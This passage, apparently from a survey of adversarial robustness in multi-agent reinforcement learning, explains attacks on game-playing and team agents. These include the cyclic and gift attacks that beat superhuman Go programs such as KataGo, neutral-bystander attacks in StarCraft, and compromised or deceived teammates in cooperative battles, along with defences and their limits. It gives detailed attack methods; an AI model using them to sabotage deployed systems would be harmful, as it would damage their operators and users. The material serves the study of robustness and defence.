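If retraining once isn't enough, a developer could keep alternating between training a new adversary and retraining the victim. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, show that this need not converge, even in simple zero-sum games. It can cycle, like self-play in rock-paper-scissors.

Liu and colleagues avoid the cycle by having the attacker learn much faster than the victim. Suppose the victim plays rock too often. The attacker switches to paper almost at once, and the victim moves a little from rock towards scissors. If the victim starts to overuse scissors, the attacker changes to rock, and the victim makes another small correction. These corrections keep the victim close to the equal mixture. If both learned at the same speed, the victim would keep adjusting to a strategy the attacker had already abandoned.

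They prove that with this method the victim's average exploitability approaches the lowest possible value in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The proof applies to policies stored as tables of probabilities, not to neural networks. In Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, the method made the victim less exploitable than training both sides at the same speed did. In robot sumo, where the worst opponent can't be computed exactly, they trained new attackers against the finished victims. These attackers did worse against the victim trained with the two-speed method than against victims trained by self-play or fictitious play.

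PATROL instead searches directly for a Nash equilibrium. Guo and colleagues prove that their training method converges to one in the limit, and report that it resists known attacks better than self-play and fictitious play in games ranging from small payoff tables to StarCraft II. A finite training run may still not reach equilibrium. An equilibrium policy also guarantees only the value of the game, so even a perfectly robust player will usually lose if the rules favour the other side.

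### Searching for positions

An attacker can also search for situations that the victim handles badly, without changing the opponent. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* with TiZero, a football program that had trained for 45 days. Each team has ten agents that each control one outfield player, so the game is zero-sum between the teams and cooperative within them.

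Their method starts from random positions of the players and the ball, then repeatedly moves everything slightly. For each new position $\theta$, it asks whether some other policy $\pi_R$ would have done better than TiZero, $\pi_T$, with TiZero controlling the opposing team in both cases:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Regret}}=V^{\theta}(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^{\theta}(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

$V^\theta$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither side scores within 128 steps. The comparison policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. The program divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups positions by the area the ball is in. For each area and each comparison policy, it keeps the position with the highest regret, so it collects many different mistakes.

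On random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the comparison policies on average. But in about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and it scored in about 70% of them. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. It also tended to shoot when a teammate was better placed, a failure of cooperation within the team.

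These numbers don't measure how often TiZero blunders in a normal match, because the search selected starting positions for their difficulty, and many might never arise. Samvelyan and colleagues also averaged only four attempts per position in a game with a lot of chance, so some of the highest scores probably reflect bad luck. The own goals and offside passes are more convincing, since a competent player would avoid them wherever the ball started.

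### Neutral bystanders

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies adversaries that belong to neither side. They are extra units on a StarCraft II battlefield or extra cars in a driving simulator, and have no official role in the victim's task. Because they may not have access to the victim's rewards, they learn from visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victim and delays to its task. Another network estimates these signals from the part of the scene the adversaries can see.

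The table shows how often the victims completed their task with and without the attack. In the StarCraft tasks, the victims fought computer-controlled units.

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squads of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
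| Junction, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

It's hard to tell how much of this is brittleness, because the victim may have had no better response. Three hostile cars, for example, could block a junction so thoroughly that no driver would get through, and the victim would then have a low score but zero regret. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner settled the question by showing that a simple change of policy could win. Peng and colleagues provide similar evidence for one StarCraft task. After retraining against the neutral agents, the victims won 80% of battles under an attack that had previously beaten them every time, so a much better response existed. But retraining also cut their win rate without the attack from 95% to 35%, which is worse forgetting than Gleave and colleagues saw.

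The researchers also tried existing defences on the one-marine task. A defence designed for tampered observations left the victim winning only 6% of battles under attack. With PATROL it won 82%, but this fell to 38% after the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them. PATROL's proof assumes a zero-sum game between two players and does not cover a third party whose numbers can change.

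## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked may have been mediocre players. Go is a harder test of the idea that zero-sum self-play produces robust policies. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary that loses to amateurs but won over 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, at superhuman settings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect Go programs to be easy to defend: the best programs are far stronger than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game there is no basic conflict between playing well and playing safely.

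In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the attacker can't fill both at once. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

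### Tree search and visits

KataGo, written by David Wu, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search tries out moves and replies before KataGo chooses a move.

The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. To decide what to examine next, it walks down the tree from the current position. At each of KataGo's own turns it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

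$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate for the positions already examined after the move, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for the move. $N$ counts the positions in this part of the tree, $n(c)$ counts those that follow the move, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploring. With $\alpha=1$ and $N=101$, a move with an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 60 examined positions scores about 0.65. A move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and 9 examined positions scores 0.70, so the search examines that move next even though its average is lower. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, using the same network.

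A "visit" is roughly one walk down the tree, so visits per move measure how much KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. At 512 visits it would be more than 600 Elo points above the best human player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games.

KataGo trains by playing against itself using search. The network learns to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search selects, which makes the next round of search stronger.

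### Training against a frozen KataGo

In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy. An attacker needs to predict the victim's moves, including its blunders. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that, at the victim's turns, it draws a move from the frozen victim's network. The search can then choose a plan that any competent player would refute, if this particular victim fails to refute it. The attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position, but doesn't need to see its weights.

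The adversary learns only from its own moves in these games because the aim is to exploit the victim, not to imitate it. Its network is small, needing about a fiftieth of the victim's computation per position, and starts from random weights. At first it would lose almost every game to the finished KataGo, so Wang and colleagues used KataGo's public training history to start with a weak early version and switch to a later one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the final network playing without search, they gradually increased the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits.

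The modified search draws the victim's replies straight from the victim's network, which is inaccurate when the victim is also searching. A more exact version runs the victim's full search inside the adversary's, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The main results use the first version, with 600 adversary visits per move.

### The passing trick

The adversary's earliest successes depended on how computers score a game. It claims one corner and scatters stones through the much larger area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are doomed and remove them. Under the computer rules used in these games, the stones stay on the board unless the groups around them are already provably safe, and an empty area that borders both colours scores for nobody. KataGo could capture the scattered stones, but it passes instead. The adversary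 then passes too, which ends the game, and wins on the points from its corner.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although one more pass would make it lose by 86. Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and it had trained on these rules more than on most others, which counts against some observers' suggestion that it was only following human etiquette.

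This adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Even a little search protects KataGo. With the more exact search, the adversary won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a new adversary.

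### The cyclic attack

The new adversary begins with a small group of its own stones and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then builds a wall around the ring. Finally, it fills the ring's liberties and captures the whole ring, a loss too large for KataGo to make up.

KataGo has many chances to save itself. According to Tseng and colleagues, the easiest defence is to capture the small inner group, which has few liberties and no way to escape. An amateur who temporarily took over from KataGo would do this practically every time. But KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the race to capture the ring can look impossible for the attacker to win, but KataGo plays elsewhere, often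 with the slightly slack moves typical of a program that is far ahead.

At 4,096 visits, well above the superhuman level, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. An equilibrium player would lose at most half on average. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

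Training the adversary took 2,223 days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14.0% of what Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo. A version with about half as much training won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule at 4,096 visits. The amount of training matters because anyone can beat a program by training a better one for longer. The adversary's losses to amateurs also show that it didn't win by being a better player overall. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had argued that such loops should become rare in Go as players get stronger, which would have made superhuman programs hard to attack in this way.

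At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues developed a similar attack, called approximate best response, to estimate how exploitable a copy of AlphaZero was. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo extends. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Estimates of AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits range from the human top 300 to slightly superhuman. The KataGo results are better evidence that superhuman play doesn't prevent exploitation, because nobody doubts that KataGo with millions of visits is superhuman in ordinary games.

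### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, although its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

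Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on an online Go server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The attack is therefore a general plan that people can understand and use, unlike attacks that slightly alter thousands of pixels.

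Still, KataGo's failure is much narrower than that of the self-play agents in Hanabi, which did badly even with ordinary partners. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or used it to analyse games, but to Wang and colleagues' knowledge, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took a targeted search, not just unfamiliar opponents, although people could use the attack once they knew about it.

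### Hand-made positions and the gift attack

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

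Tseng and colleagues tested networks trained for longer on the hand-made positions. Fine-tuning the attacker raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The attack was less successful when KataGo searched more. One fine-tuned attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

They also found the "gift attack", which doesn't involve rings. Most versions of Go have a "superko" rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit, in a shape where a player would normally capture one stone back. Superko forbids this recapture, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life. One of the inputs to KataGo's network marks the moves that superko forbids, but the rule affects games so rarely that the network may have learned to neglect this input.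 The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network. After another 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, it built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

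### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions can cover only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new ones by training the victim and its adversaries in turn. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, the victim trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary play.

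With at least 16 visits, each new victim usually beat every earlier attacker. After nine rounds, one more attacker trained against the final victim won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All the attackers in the series used rings, which differed in size, location and inner shape in ways that hardly matter to a human defender.

Another attacker started from a version of the original adversary from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained only against the final victim. It still learned a cyclic attack, winning 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

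As in the robot contests, retraining also weakened ordinary play, even though most of the training games here were self-play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended network that retraining started from won 66% of games against the final victim.

### Replacing the network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks used convolutional networks, though this is only probable for the closed-source ones. A convolution combines each point with its neighbours, so information about a distant part of the board has to pass through many layers. Such a network might learn a local test of group safety that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a new program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can relate distant patches within a single layer.

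"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" estimates that its vision-transformer program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move. The program also won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary fine-tuned against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits. A shared convolutional design therefore can't fully explain why Go programs are vulnerable to these attacks.

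The table gives the main results. The last column is the total compute used for the attacker, including its earlier versions, as a percentage of the victim's training compute. The figure for the original attack is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
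| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
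| After nine rounds | Separate cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Attacking the transformer took much more compute than training it. The transformer was trained for only 563 processor-days, while the original adversary took about four times as many. Retuning that adversary took about another 409 processor-days, or 73% of the transformer's training compute. The result shows that the transformer shares the weakness, but it isn't evidence that someone with few resources could have found it.

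### Why rings cause trouble

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who wrote KataGo, gives an example of a rule of thumb that fails on groups that form a ring. If the opponent holds at least two of the four diagonal points around an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning that it won't protect the group. But a ring can have two apparently false eyes and still live. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports another theory of Wu's, that KataGo may have learned to count liberties in a way that works on groups that branch like a tree but fails on rings. For instance, a network could pass counts from stone to stone, which on a ring would count the same liberties repeatedly and make the group look safer than it is.

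Self-play does little to correct such a mistake. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and both copies judge them in the same way. An opponent that judged rings correctly would steer the game towards one and win, but a copy with the same wrong estimate has no reason to try. Zero-sum self-play rewards a player for exploiting the other's weaknesses only if its exploration finds them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing a single, equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration and leave the network stuck.

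Some evidence suggests that the vulnerability comes more from the rarity of rings than from self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 of the adversary's recorded games. A plain convolutional network had what they call an attack probability of 70.44%, although it had never trained by self-play. A network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers reduced this to 23.91%. Architecture therefore matters to some extent, but recorded games only test resistance to an old attack, and KataGo's defences had also looked good before anyone retuned the attacker.

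A lack of examples can't fully explain the failures either. During the nine rounds, the victim played many games that depended on a ring, yet it failed again whenever the shape changed. A human beginner can learn the idea from a few examples, a comparison Wu also makes in Go Magic's interview. Fights can differ in the number of groups involved and in each group's liberties and eyes, so there are enormously many possible fights, and a network that gets most of them right will still get some wrong.

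### Does defence make attacks too expensive?

Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. Some of the later results support this. The original adversary won 94% of games at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 processor-days of training. The separate attacker that faced the nine-round victim trained for about 1,400 processor-days but won only 4% at the same number of visits, and its progress had stalled. Over the nine rounds, training the victims also took much less compute than training the adversaries (282 processor-days compared with 5,114).

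Most of the defence budget therefore went into finding attacks to defend against. The defender also has to cover every kind of ring, because an attacker needs only one that works. Finding one can take little compute for someone who already has a good attacker, and 293 processor-days were enough to break the May 2024 network. The amount of training an attack needs is also hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days and then suddenly became effective against a victim with a lot of search, so a stalled attack doesn't prove that the victim is safe.

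All these programs learn much as AlphaZero does. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying policy-space response oracles instead, or methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as the one used to train the Stratego program DeepNash. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack, since a frozen program can keep losing to the same trick.

Wu said more recently, in the interview, that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying research problem is "still unsolved". KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is an improvement in ordinary play, which was already superhuman when the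 cyclic attack succeeded. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks yet.

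## Attacks on cooperative teams

An attacker can also disrupt a cooperative team by taking control of one of its agents or feeding that agent false observations. The other agents keep the policies they learned when the team trained together for a shared reward. Those policies would work well with the original partner, but the agents never trained with a version of it that worked against them.

Many of the experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and a script built into the game controls the enemy. The script doesn't learn, so it counts as part of the environment, and the agents are playing a common-payoff game. As Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent sees only what is within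 9 units of its soldier. It can move, stop, attack a chosen enemy or use a special ability such as healing. The team earns points for damage, kills and victory, usually rescaled so that a perfect game is worth about 20. Good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, because an enemy keeps shooting until it is dead.

### Deceiving one soldier

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a team of five agents that fights an identical enemy squad. The team had trained with QMIX, a method in which each agent's network estimates the value of its own actions and a second network combines these values into an estimate of the team's reward. The second network, which is only needed in training, learns from games in which every agent tries to choose well, so it predicts the team's reward poorly when one agent behaves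 badly.

The attack therefore has two steps. First, the researchers treat the other four soldiers as part of the environment and use reinforcement learning to find the actions of the fifth that reduce the team's reward the most. They then alter the fifth soldier's observation until its own network chooses the harmful action. Changing a single number in the observation often doesn't work, because a change in the soldier's health, for instance, tends to raise or lower the value of every action together. The attack changes two numbers at a time, chosen to raise the value of the harmful action and lower the values of the others.

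The table shows the team's results when the researchers controlled the soldier directly and when they only altered its observations.

| Attacked soldier | Team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| Actions its own network rates lowest | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Learned harmful actions | 9.4 | 0% |
| Normal network, false observations | 9.4 | 0% |

False observations did almost exactly as much harm as a takeover. But the alterations weren't tiny. They totaled 8.3 on average across 96 numbers that each range from −1 to 1, about the same as moving four of them from one end of their range to the other. The attacker also needed the victim's network weights for the second step.

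The fall in win rate from 99.8% to 0% may overstate how brittle the team is, because a soldier that acts at random already brings the win rate down to 3.4% and accounts for 84% of the lost reward. The learned attack makes the soldier leave its team, hide until the others are nearly dead and then walk towards the enemy to be killed. The other four soldiers have to fight five enemies, and perhaps no policy could win that battle reliably.

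### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Suppose agent $i$ normally follows $\pi_i$ and its teammates follow $\pi_{-i}$, and that under attack the agent follows $\alpha$ instead. If $J$ is the team's expected return, the loss splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-J(\alpha,\pi_{-i})=\underbrace{J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\sigma}J(\alpha,\sigma)}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{\max_{\sigma}J(\alpha,\sigma)-J(\alpha,\pi_{-i})}_{\text{regret}}$$

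The maximum is the most that any teammates could earn alongside the corrupted agent. If the best possible teammates in the StarCraft battle could have earned 12, then 8 of the 10.6 lost points were unavoidable and 2.6 came from the other soldiers' poor reactions. Lin and colleagues didn't measure that maximum, so we can't calculate the split from their experiment.

A two-player zero-sum game doesn't have this problem, because the adversary replaces an opponent who was never helping the victim, so any shortfall below the value of the game comes from the victim's own play. We therefore can't conclude that cooperation makes policies more brittle by comparing the team's 0% with KataGo's losses. Only the regret term is comparable, and to estimate it, a study must show what other teammates would have done in the same situation.

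### Steering the majority

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* trains a compromised agent to make its teammates choose badly, rather than just stop working itself. The attacker controls one agent and doesn't need the others' weights. It can use the full state of the game during training, but afterwards must act on that agent's observations alone.

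The attack needs a measure of how much the traitor influences a victim. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the traitor's action $a^\alpha$ reveals about the victim's next action $a^\nu$. Leaving out the current state and the other agents' actions, on which every term depends, it is

$$I(a^\alpha;a^\nu)=H(a^\nu)-H(a^\nu\mid a^\alpha)$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty. The traitor can raise this number without influencing anyone. If it acts in a way that makes the victims' next moves easy to predict, for example by going along with whatever they are about to do, the second term shrinks. In tests, a traitor rewarded for mutual information often did worse than one trained with the simple attack of Gleave and colleagues, which rewards only the damage.

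The researchers therefore drop the second term and measure influence in one direction. They train a network to predict each victim's next action, and average its predictions over the actions the traitor might take. A second learning agent, used only in training, proposes a target action for each victim. It learns by trial and error which combination of targets hurts the whole team, since three individually poor moves may do less damage than three reasonable moves that don't fit together. At each step, the traitor's reward is

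$$r_t+\lambda\sum_i c_{t,i}$$

where $r_t$ is the damage to the team, $c_{t,i}$ is how close victim $i$'s predicted action comes to its target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence. With $\lambda=0$, this is Gleave and colleagues' attack.

In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the traitor drew some of its teammates north while the rest went straight east. The first group to arrive faced the whole enemy squad alone. When the others came, the teammates shot at different enemies instead of concentrating their fire. The traitor also walked up to the enemy to be killed, so some of the loss was unavoidable, but the late arrivals and scattered shots were mistakes by uncompromised agents.

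The attack did more damage than the other attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. All the attacks controlled the same agent, so losing that agent's help can't by itself explain the difference. However, the result is only indirect evidence of regret, because a more effective attack may also lower the best result the teammates could achieve. This is especially likely in six of the tasks, where the agents control different joints of one simulated robot and a sabotaged leg can make it fall however well the other agents act.

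The same study has a clearer case with ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The attacker controlled one robot and was scored on the distance between the robots, so it could raise its score simply by driving its robot away. Under four other attacks, the attacker's robot did only that, and the other nine gathered as usual. Even under the new attack, which was the strongest, only one of the nine followed the attacker's robot instead of the group.

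### Training with broken teamwork

Lee and colleagues trained StarCraft teams to cope when their members can't coordinate. At the start of each training game, their program randomly splits the team into two groups. It sets to zero the parts of each group's observations that reveal most about the other group. In one example with eight marines, it zeroed 35 numbers in one marine's observation, which matched the entries describing the other seven. The program also sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that carry as little information as possible about what the larger group is doing, which in practice often means retreating. It replaces actions more often once the team wins at least 80% of its games.

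They then tested the trained teams with one randomly chosen soldier disabled, which gave every team the same handicap. A disabled soldier contributes nothing but doesn't mislead its teammates. The table compares their method with two variants that distort the selected observations instead of blanking them.

| Training | Eight marines, one disabled | Mixed squad of ten, one disabled |
|---|---|---|
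| Observations blanked | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Random noise added | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Gradient attack added | 38.5% | 77.6% |

This comparison comes closest to separating the two kinds of loss. The best-trained team won 88.4% of its games with seven working marines, so the battle can still be won after losing a marine. The team that won 38.5% therefore had a regret of at least 49.9 percentage points. Much of the damage from a missing teammate can come from how the others react.

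In the eight-marine battle, the better-trained team learned to send a healthy marine forward when another became vulnerable. In the mixed squad, the medical unit normally goes to wounded soldiers. When an attack drove it away, the wounded soldiers learned to go to it, get healed and return to the fight. Lee and colleagues say that such behaviour rarely emerges from standard training, where the medical unit is always in place.

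Robustness to one attack often didn't carry over to another, as with the retrained Go programs. Teams trained against a gradient attack or a coordinated attack on actions often did well against that attack, but their win rates dropped sharply under the interaction-breaking attack. Lee and colleagues' teams held up better across the attacks they tried. But these attacks all existed before the test. Nobody trained a new traitor at length against the finished teams, whereas Tseng and colleagues did train a new attacker this way against KataGo.

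### Inferring who is sound

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) presents a defence for teams whose agents don't know which teammate is corrupt. If they knew, they could ignore that teammate and work with the rest. In distributed computing, "Byzantine" describes a component that may fail in any way, including deliberately. The defence gives every agent a hidden type, sound or corrupt, which stays fixed for the length of a game. Each agent learns a policy that depends on its current belief about the others' types, and it updates this belief as it watches them act.

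For example, two robots can carry a crate together for 10 points, or our robot can carry small boxes alone for 4. If a corrupt partner drops the crate, the team loses 20 points. If the partner is corrupt with probability $p$, trying to carry the crate earns an average of $10(1-p)-20p=10-30p$ points, which beats working alone only if $p$ is below 0.2.

Suppose that 40% of partners in training are corrupt. Our robot should work alone in the first round and watch how its partner handles a simple job. A sound partner does it correctly 90% of the time and a corrupt one 30% of the time. After a correct job, Bayes' rule gives

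$$P(\text{corrupt}\mid\text{correct})=\frac{0.4\times 0.3}{0.4\times 0.3+0.6\times 0.9}\approx 0.18$$

This is just low enough for our robot to risk the crate in the second round. After a failed job, the probability rises to 0.82, and our robot keeps working alone. This policy averages 8.4 points over two rounds, compared with 8 for always working alone and −4 for always trusting the partner.

On a team with no corrupt members, the cautious robot earns 4 points in the first round. In the second, it earns 10 if its partner does the simple job correctly and 4 if the partner slips, or 9.4 on average. Its total is 13.4, about a third less than the 20 a trusting robot would have earned. The loss would be proportionally smaller over a long game, because the robot needs to establish trust only once. It would disappear if corrupt partners were so rare in training that the robot learned to trust at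 once, but then the robot would have no defence in the first round. A traitor can also gain the cautious robot's trust by doing every simple job correctly, then sabotage the crate job.

Robust training doesn't always lower performance without attacks. On a version of the StarCraft benchmark with random squads and starting positions, Lee and colleagues' teams also beat teams trained with the other methods when there was no attack, perhaps because they had trained in more varied situations. Their agents don't explicitly infer types.

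A belief about types also helps only against the kind of corruption it describes. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained with this defence against corrupted actions remained vulnerable to altered observations.

### Weaknesses from the training method

Li and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically. They trained teams on 18 tasks, including robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids, using 34 settings of the training program and five random seeds per setting. They then subjected the teams to 13 kinds of disturbance and tested robustness and recovery separately, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

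Teams that performed better in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances better, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to small disturbances of every agent also did not reliably predict robustness to a larger disturbance of one agent. A developer who adds a little noise to all the sensors and sees good results therefore still knows little about how much harm one compromised robot could cause.

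Their test of recovery, which they call resilience, is relevant to whether the loss was avoidable. They run a team under attack, stop the attack, and start a new episode from the position the team has reached. The attacked agent now works normally again, so the score no longer drops because that agent isn't doing its part. However, a low score could still reflect a position that is bad for any team rather than a poor policy.

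Parameter sharing is a common training technique in which all the agents use the same network, which saves training time because each agent's experience improves all the others. On these tasks, it often lowered normal performance, robustness and recovery together. Li and colleagues suggest that agents with different jobs need different policies, and that a shared policy is more vulnerable when other agents are disturbed. Sharing did help in StarCraft, and a further analysis supported using it for teams of identical agents. By choosing the best settings for each task, Li and colleagues raised normal performance by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and recovery by 60%. Some of the fragility in other studies may therefore come from poorly chosen settings rather than from cooperation.

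*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021) argues that techniques designed specifically for cooperation give attackers new targets. One is the mean-field approximation, in which each member of a large group responds to the average of the others instead of tracking each one. If an attacker shifts 100 agents' observations by 0.01 each in random directions, the shifts mostly cancel and typically move the average by about 0.001. Shifts in the same direction move it by the full 0.01, although no single agent's data looks more suspicious than it would with random shifts.

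A second technique gives the team a "public belief", a probability distribution over everyone's private information that each member can calculate from their shared observations. This belief helps members interpret each other's actions, but an attacker who alters it can mislead the team without changing the observations. The third target is agents that choose between cooperating and defecting in games like the prisoner's dilemma. An attacker could make each agent more likely to believe that the others are defecting, until it defects too.

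Fujimoto and Pedersen tested only the attack on public beliefs. Two players each receive one of 12 items, send each other one of 12 signals, and then privately request a trade. They score a point if both request the correct exchange. Undisturbed pairs found the optimal policy almost every time within 1,000 training episodes, while pairs whose beliefs the researchers had altered found it much less often. But the alterations were large, 0.3 to 0.7 on probabilities between 0 and 1, and the researchers applied them during training. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can stop a team from learning to cooperate, but not that an attacker can make an already trained team fail.

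### Attackers with almost no access

Most of these attackers need either the victim's network or long practice in a simulator. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an attacker could do with neither. Their first attacker can read and alter the agents' observations, but never sees their actions, rewards or networks. It exploits the fact that teammates usually see related things. If three robots are near the same object, for example, two of their observations help to predict the third. The attacker trains a network $f$ to make such predictions, then looks for small alterations $\delta$ that make them as wrong as possible:

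$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation and $o_{-i}$ are the other agents' observations. In StarCraft, the alterations might make each soldier see a different enemy as the weakest, so the team no longer concentrates its fire.

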